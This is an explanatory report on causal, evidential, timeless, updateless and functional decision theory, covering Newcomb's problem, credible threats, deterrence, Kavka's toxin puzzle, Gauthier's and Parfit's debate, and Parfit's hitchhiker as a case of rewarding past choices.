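# Threats, punishment and reward under causal and timeless decision theory

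## What do causal, timeless and functional decision theory tell an agent to do?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what will follow from its choice. The agent can be a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. The rival theories recommend the same option for most choices. Their recommendations differ when someone has forecast the agent's choice and acted on the forecast. For example, a blackmailer might write only to people he expects to pay, or a general might hold off an attack because he expects the other side to hit back. Should the person who gets the letter pay? If the general attacks anyway, should the other side hit back even though doing so repairs nothing? The answers depend on how an agent should compare the results of its options, which philosophers have argued about since 1969 using a puzzle about two boxes.

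### Expected utility

The theories share a core. The agent considers each act open to it, lists the outcomes that might follow, and gives each outcome a utility, which is a number for how much the agent wants it. It multiplies each utility by the probability of the outcome, adds up the products, and takes the act with the largest sum. For someone who values every dollar equally, a one-in-ten chance of $50 is worth $5 and beats $4 in the hand. In symbols, the expected utility of an act a is

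EU(a) = Σ P(o would follow if the agent did a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes o.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats the main theories as different ways of calculating the probability that an outcome would follow if the agent took a given action. People who want the same things and use the same formula for expected utility can still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about what would happen if the agent acted otherwise.

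### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or box B alone ("one-boxing"). A predictor (anyone or anything that acts on a forecast of what the agent will do) has already studied the agent and left. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Her forecasts are right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all this.

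| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. It picks the a that maximises E(V | Act = a, Obs = x), the expected value of its final utility V given that it does a and has observed x. Someone who learns that she has taken one box should be 99% confident that it is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth only 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the EDT agent takes one box.

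Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects are best, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. The predictor has gone, and nothing the agent does now can put money into box B or take it out. Call p the chance that the box is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p happens to be. The CDT agent takes both. In symbols, it picks the act a that maximises

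E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x).

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causal relations with diagrams in which arrows run from each cause to its effects. To work out do(Act = a), the agent sets its act to a, removes the arrows leading into the act, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. The contents of box B are not downstream of the act, so p does not change.

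A predictor who knows that an agent reasons like this will nearly always leave the box empty. CDT agents therefore average about $11,000 and EDT agents about $990,000. Causal theorists know this and still defend taking both boxes. In their view, the predictor pays people for being irrational, much as an eccentric might pay people to believe that the sky is green, and the two-boxer did as well as anyone could have done with the boxes in front of her. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards the act she forecasts, however the agent reasons, so any agent can get the reward by predictably taking one box.

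Neutral arguments are hard to find here. The argument for two-boxing compares the rows of the table column by column, which makes sense only if the contents of the box stay fixed when the act varies, and the two sides disagree about whether they do. The argument from wealth assumes that a choice is rational if agents who choose that way end up better off. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who sides with the two-boxers, identifies this second assumption in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) as the intuition that drives the whole project.

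The predictor does not need to be 99% accurate. With these sums, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever she is right more than 50.05% of the time, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it handles some other correlations badly. In the imaginary world of the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, while avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them cancer; people without it have a 1% risk. The EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. The CDT agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this case badly confused, since it requires an agent who does not know her own desires, and they offer a cleaner one. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very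 rarely, a cosmic ray flips her choice, and she must pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. An EDT agent who is already almost sure she will take the $1 treats taking the $100 as evidence that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1.

### Two calculators

Functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to get both cases right by telling the agent to take one box and to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a forecast depends on the agent's choice in a way that a lesion does not, and use calculators to explain the difference.

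If someone enters 6288 + 1048 on two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both show 7336. Neither display causes the other, yet anyone who reads one knows what the other shows, because both calculators compute the same sum. This relation between things that compute the same function is called subjunctive dependence. A coincidental match does not involve such dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would have left the one in Tokyo pink. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a clerk who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written a different number if the sum had come out differently.

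The agent's way of deciding corresponds to the sum, and the forecast and the choice correspond to the two calculators' displays. A good predictor uses a model of the agent, in her head, on paper or in software, to work through the reasoning that the agent will later follow. The forecast and the choice match because the same calculation produces both. The agent's choice today does not change yesterday's forecast, just as one calculator does not change the other. If the predictor's model is rough or the agent is partly random, the two match less often and the dependence is weaker.

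An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision function that gives the best results across everything that depends on that output. In symbols, it picks the a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's decision procedure given its probabilities P, its diagram G of what depends on what, and its observations x. The CDT agent sets the point in the diagram that represents its physical act. The FDT agent sets the output of the decision procedure, which is further up the diagram, and recalculates everything below it, including both the act and the predictor's forecast.

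In Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent supposes that its decision function outputs "one box". The predictor then very probably foresaw one-boxing, so the box is full with probability 0.99 and the expected payoff is $990,000. If the agent supposes that the output is "both boxes", the expected payoff is $11,000, so it takes one box. EDT gives the same figures but calculates them differently, and the difference matters in the smoking case. Cancer does not depend on the output of anybody's decision function, so the FDT agent keeps the risk of cancer fixed when it compares its options, and it smokes.

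The same reasoning applies to two players who are sure to reason alike. Suppose they sit in separate rooms and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Two CDT players defect and get $1,000 each, because defecting gains each player $1,000 whatever the other does. Two FDT players cooperate, because they recognize that the same function determines both moves.

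### Precommitment, follow-through and policies

A CDT agent can also get the million if it acts early enough. Yudkowsky (2010) points out in *Timeless Decision Theory* that the agent would irrevocably resolve to take one box if it could do so before the predictor makes her forecast, because the resolution would cause her to fill the box. Binding oneself in advance to a later act is called precommitment. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, precommitting raises the agent's expected payoff by $979,000. A minute after the forecast, the agent would expect to lose money by precommitting.

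In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) extend this idea to an agent that can rewrite its own program. A CDT agent would rewrite itself to do well against forecasts made after the change. It would see no reason to protect itself against forecasts based on a copy of its earlier code, since the change cannot affect them. Precommitment therefore fixes CDT only for forecasts that depend on the agent's code after the change.

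All of this also applies without boxes or superhuman predictors. Yudkowsky borrows a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen in which one player, Row, moves first, and the other, Column, sees the move and responds. The names of the moves do not matter. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column answers No-U | Column answers U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

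Whatever Row has done, Column gains 1 by answering U. Row expects this and plays D, so both get 2. If Column could bind itself to answer No-D with No-U, Row would play No-D and both would do better, with payoffs of 4 and 3. But once Row has moved, Column loses 1 by keeping its word and gains nothing in return.

Follow-through means carrying out a promise or threat after the other party has acted. A threat raises the same difficulty as Column's promise. The threatener makes it known that it will harm the target unless it gets its way. If the target refuses, the harm comes too late to change the refusal and usually leaves the threatener worse off too. A threatener who considers only what its act will now cause has no reason to follow through, and a target who knows this has little reason to be afraid.

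Column's promise is one part of a policy, a rule that fixes what an agent does for each thing it might observe. Column can observe two moves and has two answers to each, so it has four possible policies. An agent that judges acts one at a time ends up with "U after either move". An agent that judges whole policies, and faces a player who can foresee which one it will follow, does better with "No-U after No-D, and U after D", which gives it 3 instead of 2. Both agents have the same preferences and know the same rules, but they differ in whether they see themselves as choosing single acts or whole policies.

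### From TDT to UDT to FDT

Philosophers had already defended choosing policies, an idea Soares and Fallenstein trace to David Gauthier in 1994. The version that matters for threats by predictors took shape in 2009 on LessWrong, an internet forum. In March of that year, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100. On heads, he pays the agent far more, but only if he predicted that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that once the coin has come up tails, CDT and EDT agents refuse, although both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss.

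Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) that August, having seen little hope that Yudkowsky would soon publish the theory he had been hinting at. Dai imagines an agent that has its own source code S and a string X of all its memories and sensory data, and that must choose an output string Y. This was the beginning of updateless decision theory (UDT): choose the policy that looks best before any observation, and follow it afterwards. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes a mature version as a formula. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

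EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where E ranges over the ways things might go and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E on the supposition that it implements f. It finds the best mapping, f\*, before looking at its input at all. Then it reads the input X and returns f\*(X). What the agent has seen decides which line of the policy applies, and plays no part in deciding which policy is best.

Yudkowsky answered with a sketch of his own theory, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and a long paper the year after. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it runs, wherever anyone runs or predicts that computation. The argument starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows each machine's complete starting state but has not done the multiplication does not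 know what either will show. A standard causal diagram makes the two results independent, given those starting states, but if the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, the one on Venus surely does too. Yudkowsky concludes that the diagram needs an extra node for the unknown result of the calculation, with arrows to both machines, and that an agent deciding what to do should vary the corresponding node for its own decision.

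The texts mostly suggest that a TDT agent first updates on what it has observed and then chooses an act, rather than choosing a policy. This difference matters a good deal for threats. The formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* evaluates the consequences of each output given the "rest of universe", which would naturally include what the agent has seen. Yudkowsky also says there that Nesov and Dai's updateless theory may have solved a problem that TDT leaves open. Soares and Fallenstein likewise credit Dai with policy selection, and credit Yudkowsky and, independently, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the idea of varying the logical output.

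The better reading of what Yudkowsky wrote is that TDT updates, but the evidence is not conclusive. In his 2010 paper, he describes the procedure in words and defers the formal algorithm. His 2009 claim that TDT gets Parfit's hitchhiker right (a case about paying a rescuer after you are already safe) is also hard to reconcile with an agent that updates in the ordinary way.

FDT, from 2017, replaces TDT and keeps its node for the decision function, but handles observations differently. The agent varies the output of FDT(P, G, x), where x is the observation, and does not treat x as a settled fact about the world when it compares its options. A variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows the effect. The predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind upon seeing two full boxes. The agent sees two full boxes.

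CDT and EDT agents take both boxes when they see that box B is full, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The FDT agent considers what would happen if its function returned "one box" on the input "full". With probability 0.99, the predictor would have foreseen this, and the agent would get $1,000,000. With probability 0.01, she would have erred, and the agent would find box B empty and take both boxes for $1,000. The expected payoff is $990,010. If the function returned "both boxes" instead, the agent would see a full box B only if the predictor erred, which has probability 0.01, and the expected payoff would be $11,000. The FDT agent therefore takes only box B when it sees that the box is full, and leaves the $1,000.

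The same difference appears when the agent sees a blackmail letter instead of full boxes. An agent that updates on the letter treats its arrival as settled. It compares what the blackmailer demands with the harm it expects if it refuses, and pays whenever the harm is greater. An agent that chooses a policy also considers that a blackmailer who predicts well would never send the letter to someone whose policy is to refuse. CDT agents are of the first kind, and so are TDT agents on the better reading. UDT and FDT agents are of the second kind, and this report uses the term *timeless agent* only for them. Critics of FDT object most strongly to this reasoning about policies, because the letter has already arrived when the agent decides.

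The FDT formula above picks an act for the current observation. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their notes that they prefer a version that, like UDT, picks a whole policy. They leave that version aside because, as far as they can tell, the two differ only in some dilemmas with several agents. Threats always involve at least two agents, so the difference may matter for them.

### Outputs that a function does not have

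FDT has no agreed account of one step in its own procedure. To compare its options, the agent must ask what would follow if its decision function gave each possible output. But logic fixes which output the function gives. If FDT(P, G, x) is in fact "refuse", then "suppose it were pay" is the same kind of supposition as "suppose 6288 + 1048 were 3159", and it is unclear what else would be different in such a world. Philosophers call these conditionals counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they lack a satisfactory theory of them and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula works only once someone has supplied the diagram G, which must already have arrows from the function to everything that depends on it. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares consider finding a comparable method for the arrows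 from the function to be perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Defenders of FDT point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction, and that people often notice others predicting them and take it into account. Yudkowsky adds that every deliberating agent imagines doing things it will not do, and that in a deterministic world all but one of those imagined choices are impossible. The agent can still deliberate because it does not yet know which one is possible. This seems right, and it removes the suspicion that FDT agents are doing something uniquely strange, but it does not settle where to draw the arrows in the graph FDT uses to represent what depends on the agent's decision.

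This gap affects how FDT agents respond to threats. If the threatener runs a copy of the target's source code, the diagram is easy to draw. But a human extortionist with a hunch about the target's temper isn't computing anything much like the target's decision function, and no theorem establishes how much the hunch would have changed if the function's output had been different. Two careful followers of FDT could therefore draw different diagrams for the same extortion letter, and one would pay while the other refused.

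## Why does a causal agent not punish or reward what is already done?

Suppose an agent threatens to harm a person unless she does what it wants, and her compliance is worth 1,000 to the agent. The harm would be worse for her than complying, so she would comply if she expected the agent to carry out the threat. She refuses, and punishing her would cost the agent 100 in money and effort.

A CDT agent treats the refusal as fixed, because nothing it does now can cause her to have complied. Punishing her gives −100 and not punishing her gives 0, so the agent does not punish her. The lost 1,000 does not affect the comparison, since the agent has lost it either way.

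The answer is the same if she refused only because she had forecast, with 99% accuracy, that the agent would not punish her. The agent may know this and wish it were a different kind of agent, but it can no longer affect her forecast, just as it cannot affect the contents of box B. Only an agent that judges whole policies would include the 1,000 in its calculation.

Rewards work the same way. Suppose the agent promises her 100 for complying, and she complies. It already has the 1,000, so paying her would only lose it 100, and it doesn't pay. If she foresees this, she will not comply, and the agent misses a deal that would have left it 900 better off.

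### Credible threats

Game theorists call a threat credible if the threatener would want to carry it out once the target had refused. They check this by backward induction, working out the last move first and then the move before it. Here the target foresees that the agent will not punish a refusal, so she refuses.

The plans also look stable if she plans to comply and the agent plans to punish any refusal. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, since she would be punished if she refused, and the agent never has to spend the 100 if she complies. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. But the agent would abandon its plan if she did refuse. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter standard in 1965, according to Econlib's biography of him. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if each player's plan is still the best one from every point in the game onwards, including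 points the players never reach. The pair in which she refuses and the agent does nothing meets this standard, but the pair with the threat does not.

So the agent does badly because it is free not to respond to what has been done. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to this kind of result around 1960. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) credits him with observing that someone who wants to deter others may gain from being irrational, having fewer options, or lacking information. For example, a small country may deter a larger one from invading if it is disposed to resist even when resistance would be suicidal.

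The problem can remain even when the agent faces many targets in turn and could punish the early ones to deter later ones. Selten examined such a case in *The Chain Store Paradox*, a 1974 working paper that he published in a journal in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town, one after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain decides whether to share the market or start a price war. The payoffs in each town are as follows.

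| | Chain store | Local rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Rival enters, chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Rival enters, chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

The chain ends up with 40 if it shares every market, and would end up with 85 if price wars in the first three towns frightened off the other 17 rivals. Most people would start the price wars. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains why backward induction recommends sharing instead. In the twentieth town there is no later rival to frighten off, so the chain shares the market whatever it has done before. In the nineteenth, a price war could be worth its cost only if it frightened off the twentieth rival, who already knows that the chain will share. The chain therefore shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. "Always fight" paired with "never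 enter" is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not subgame perfect.

Selten thought the induction was valid but found its advice hard to believe, and he called this conflict the paradox. He argued that people behave differently from the players in game theory because their rationality is limited, and he sketched a theory of decision-making on several levels to explain the difference.

CDT alone does not commit the chain to sharing every market, because a CDT agent takes into account that a price war can influence the rivals who choose after it. The induction also assumes that every player remains sure of how the others reason, even after the chain has fought ten price wars that the induction ruled out. Robert Rosenthal (1981) rejects game theorists' usual approach to this kind of game and would instead have each player assign its own probabilities to all the later moves, then work backwards using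 those. With ten towns to come, a price war costs the chain 2 now and gains it 3 for every later rival who stays out because of it, so it pays if it lowers each later rival's chance of entering by about 7 percentage points on average.

### Reputation, binding and revenge

Reputation is the most ordinary reason for a causal agent to punish. Suppose a second target is watching in the original example. Punishing the first target's refusal is worthwhile if it raises the second target's chance of complying by more than 10 percentage points, since 10% of the 1,000 gained from compliance equals the 100 lost by punishing. If 20 targets are watching, an increase of more than half a percentage point for each is enough. The agent does not care about the past refusal itself, so it would punish just as readily if the watching targets merely believed that someone had refused.

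Milgrom and Roberts (1982) examine when this kind of reputation can arise among players who all reason well. If the line of possible entrants never ends, there is an equilibrium in which the chain's threat to fight is credible, though there are many other equilibria. If the line is finite, the rivals' uncertainty about the chain can stop the induction, as they and, separately, David Kreps and Robert Wilson found. With the payoffs above, a rival stays out if she thinks a price war is more likely than not. If the chain fights early, later rivals can still suspect that it enjoys fighting, but they stop suspecting this once it shares a market. This motive for fighting weakens as the last town approaches, and it is absent if nobody will hear of the punishment.

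A causal agent can also bind itself before the target decides. Kavka lists the kinds of "retaliation-agent" a defender might hand control to: a machine programmed to retaliate automatically, a person known to be eager to punish the offence, or the defender's own future self, suitably altered. A CDT agent has the same reason to do this as to resolve in advance to take one box, since it influences what the other party does. The target has to learn of the arrangement before deciding, because a secret machine would only add the risk of spending the 100.

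Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, points out that when the time comes, a bound agent carries out a plan it chose earlier, much as an automaton would, and no longer makes a decision. If a machine installed on Monday punishes a refusal on Tuesday, CDT has to justify only the decision to install it.

Schwarz also doubts that agents should bind themselves in advance against situations they have no particular reason to expect. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new case, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 while two-boxers leave with $1,001,000. An agent with a standing commitment to punish could lose out in the same way if it met someone who attacks committed punishers on sight. A defender of FDT could reply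 that people who reward trustworthy or resolute characters are far more common than such demons, which seems right in ordinary life. But CDT agents can also accept this claim about frequency and bind themselves accordingly.

A taste for revenge changes the payoffs. If the agent would enjoy the target's suffering as much as a gain of 150, punishing her gives 150 − 100 = 50, so a CDT agent punishes. This is consistent with CDT, which takes the agent's preferences as given. A target who knows about the taste has good reason to comply. Whether to give an agent this taste on purpose is a separate question, because the agent will also punish when doing so deters nobody.

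### An agent that can rewrite itself

A program that can change its own code can always bind itself to a course of action. It could turn itself into an agent that punishes refusals. A CDT agent will do this, but with an odd restriction, which is easier to see in an example with dates.

Suppose the program can rewrite itself only on 1 March. On 1 May it will ask Ada and Ben each for something worth 1,000 to it. Ada copied the program's code on 1 February and will base her answer on that copy alone. Ben will read the code on 1 April. The program would carry out any punishments on 1 June, and each would leave it 100 worse off.

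On 1 March the program decides what rule to write into itself. If it writes a rule to punish Ben for refusing, he will read the rule in April and comply in May, so the rule is worth 1,000. A rule to punish Ada cannot change the copy she already has, so it won't affect whether she refuses. If she does refuse, the program will lose 100 by following the rule. The program therefore writes a rule that covers Ben but not Ada.

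Ada may be able to work out from the February code that the program will rewrite itself in March and that the new rule will not cover people who rely on older copies. If so, she refuses, and on 1 June the program does not punish her. If Ben also refuses, perhaps because he has misread the code, the program punishes him, although by June this benefits it no more than punishing Ada would. Both refuse on 1 May, but the program treats them differently because its rewrite could influence Ben's forecast but not Ada's. If Ada were going to hear about the new rule in April and take it into account, the rule would cover her as well.

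Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two players in separate rooms, to show how timing changes what a causal agent does. Two identical agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. The agent can rewrite itself at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, both copies can rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4. At time 1 the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, it does not make the change at time 3, even though its preferences are the same, because the copy is by then a separate agent whose choice it does not cause.

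Someone who has a CDT agent's old source code can exploit its reasoning. In the Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has the agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself after he has taken the code but before he decides. A CDT agent sees no benefit in committing itself to refuse, because the researcher is studying the old code and the rewrite cannot affect his decision. If the virus comes anyway, the commitment would make the agent lose $150 million instead of $100 million. If the agent is certain that the instance he is studying would not commit itself, it would even pay $49 million to avoid having the commitment installed.

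Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent left to improve itself would not arrive at a satisfactory decision theory. Their argument holds if the agent treats the researcher's copy as causally separate from itself, as a CDT agent ordinarily would. A convinced two-boxer will not see the outcome as a fault, just as they don't see the empty box in Newcomb's problem as one, because the researcher's knowledge of the old code is part of the situation the agent faces.

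### Deterrence and the toxin

Philosophers argued about the same problem decades earlier, using nuclear weapons as the example. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* traces the argument to a position strategists adopted in the 1950s. These strategists accepted that using the weapons in a full-scale exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but held that a serious threat to use them could still be rational.

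Kavka considers a nation, N, that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, since spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, but if it failed, N would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy humanity. Kavka argues that it is still right for N to form the intention, because so much depends on preventing the attack and the risk of having to retaliate is small. This contradicts the common view that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. He explains that intentions usually matter through the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention works by influencing someone else, and if it succeeds the act never happens.

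Kavka then argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention. To intend an act rationally, an agent must see its reasons as supporting the act, and this agent knows that its reasons will be conclusive against retaliating. It could pledge to retaliate anyway, but he counts that as only an attempt to intend. It follows that a good agent might have a duty to corrupt itself, for instance through a re-education programme that makes it care more about retribution than about innocent lives.

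Kavka admits that few real situations will meet his conditions, because bluffing will usually be promising. When they are met, his argument also applies to the agent with 1,000 at stake, which wants to be disposed to punish but knows that it will have no reason to punish when the time comes. Such an agent cannot form the intention to punish just by deciding to have it. It can get around this by using a machine to punish or by being rewritten, as Kavka's own list of retaliation-agents allows.

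In 1983 Kavka presented a version of the problem without war or morality. A billionaire offers a person $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire can tell what she intends, and the money will be in her account before she is due to drink. Once she has it, drinking gains her nothing. Kavka concludes that a rational person would know she was not going to drink the toxin, so she could not intend to and would not get the money.

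David Gauthier thinks she should intend to drink the toxin and then drink it. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he says it would be worth a miserable night strapped to a couch, with a time lock set to release the toxin into her mouth, if that would convince the billionaire. Simply making up her mind would be less unpleasant, and he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". If an agent does worse by its own standards because it judges each act by that act's consequences, he sees this as a fault in that way of judging. The comparison with the couch shows that the commitment is valuable, but not that a person can commit herself without the straps, which is what Kavka denied.

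### Gauthier's partial retreat

In 1984 Gauthier applied the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence. He argued that if adopting a threat was rational given what the agent knew, then carrying it out was rational too, even after the threat had failed to deter. The philosopher David Lewis disagreed. He argued in *Devil's Bargains* that it can be rational to commit oneself to irrational behaviour, but that the behaviour remains irrational.

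By 1994 Gauthier had withdrawn part of his claim. His new test is whether the agent does better by keeping its commitment than it would have done without ever making one. In his example, two farmers can help each other with their harvests, one after the other. The farmer whose crops come in first gets his neighbour's help by sincerely promising to return it. Even after returning the help, he is better off than if he had harvested alone, so he should keep his word, even if he is about to sell up and move to Florida. By the same test, an agent whose single threat has failed should not carry it out. The agent has gained nothing from the threat, and carrying it out would leave it worse off than if it had never made one. The agent also learns from the failure that making the threat was a mistake, whereas the farmer knows his promise worked because his neighbour helped him.

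Gauthier then allows for policies of making and enforcing threats. A firm with a policy of punishing price-cutters may be better off overall than if it had never adopted the policy, even when it loses money by punishing one of them. His test gives these results for the agent from the start of this section, with the total payoff in each case.

| Commitment and what happened | Keeping it | Never making it | Gauthier's 1994 answer |
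|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pay 100; the target complied | 900 | 0 | Pay |
| One threat; the target refused | −100 | 0 | Do not punish |
| Policy of threatening ten targets; nine complied | 8,900 | 0 | Punish the tenth |
| Same policy, but punishing costs 10,000 | −1,000 | 0 | Do not punish |

An unbound CDT agent with no reputation to protect neither pays nor punishes in any of the four cases. The last row represents what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would be disastrous for the agent to carry out. He concludes that a rational agent cannot sincerely make such a threat, however unlikely the threat is to fail. Nuclear retaliation, the case that began the dispute, seems to be the clearest example.

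Gauthier acknowledges that the retreat loses some beneficial bargains. In his example, a farmer values harvesting alone at 5. Exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to him and a 20% chance of being worth 0. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to promise. Under the new test, however, he would break his word if the exchange turned out to be worth 0. His neighbour gets 9 by not helping. She would get 10 if his promise were unconditional, but she can now expect only 8 from helping, so she declines. Gauthier hopes that general policies can restore some of these bargains. But then whether the agent should spend 100 on punishing the same refusal depends on whether it made the threat alone or as one of ten, and it is hard to see why nine past successes should be a reason to spend the money now.

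### Parfit's reply

Derek Parfit criticizes this use of past benefits in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (finished in 1994, published in 2001). He was responding to Gauthier's earlier writings and did not take account of *Assure and Threaten*, but his main objection also applies to the policy argument in that paper.

Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other, who can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats. He succeeds. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the other man hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for the man to refuse and die, because it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats. Gauthier at first accepted this, but later required that the agent still have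 reason to think that acquiring the disposition made its life go better. Parfit then adds that the disposition once saved the man's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has done him more good than harm overall, so on the revised view he should still refuse and die, even though he would have been free within minutes.

Gauthier could say instead that an act is rational if the disposition behind it is useful at the time of acting. Parfit objects that being trustworthy helps a person while he is negotiating an agreement, but often stops helping once the other side has done its part. A person who could then break his promise quickly and in secret would do better to lose the disposition first, so Gauthier could no longer show that keeping the promise was rational.

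In another of Parfit's examples, adapted from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him visibly insane for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. These acts achieve nothing, because the robber has seen him take the drug and needs no further proof. On Gauthier's view the acts are rational because they come from a useful disposition. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, and most readers will too.

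Gauthier also argued that we do better if we believe it rational to act on useful dispositions. Parfit answers that a belief can be useful but false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie could act rationally, the reward would not make the belief true. Parfit also rejects the claim that nobody can endorse a policy and reject the acts it requires. He replies that the policy needs only the intention, and that the acts are bad side effects, which a person can accept as part of the policy without thinking them good.

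These replies defeat the step from "rational to adopt" to "rational to carry out", at least in the general form Gauthier gave it. They do less to undermine the claim that a predictable agent does better with the disposition, because Parfit accepts it. In his island case, the man's disposition gets him killed only because the bomber makes a threat that she should have known would fail, and someone who could reliably predict him would hardly ever make that mistake. An agent that can take a drug or install a machine can get most of the benefit while agreeing with Parfit that carrying out the threat is irrational. An agent without such means, or one like the program whose code Ada copied before it could change, gets the benefit only if it is willing to carry out the threat when the time comes.

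## When would a timeless agent punish or reward a past choice?

A timeless agent rewards or punishes a past choice if, judged from before the choice, a policy of doing so gives better results than a policy of doing neither. Such a policy works through other people's forecasts of the agent, so its results depend heavily on how accurate those forecasts are. Rewards are the easier case, and the standard example of one is Parfit's hitchhiker.

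### Paying the driver

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine there. She cannot enforce the deal once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. These figures come from Yudkowsky and Soares.

In the city, a CDT agent keeps its money, because the rescue has already happened and paying would only cost it $1,000. An EDT agent also keeps its money, because it already knows it is safe and by paying would learn only that it was $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there.

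An FDT agent considers what would follow if its decision function returned "pay" on the input "safe in the city". The driver's judgement depends on the same output, so the agent compares a policy of paying with a policy of not paying.

| Policy in the city | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver errs (1%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Rescue, for $1,000 | Death, as bad as losing $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
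| Do not pay | Death, as bad as losing $1,000,000 | Free rescue | $990,000 |

The agent pays. The expected costs are calculated from the published figures, assuming that the driver misjudges honest and dishonest people equally often. Paying is then the better policy whenever the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time, because the fare is so small compared with a life. Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar point about another dilemma in an exchange of letters published by MIRI. He thinks a predictor who is right 51% of the time would probably be accurate enough if the stakes were far enough apart.

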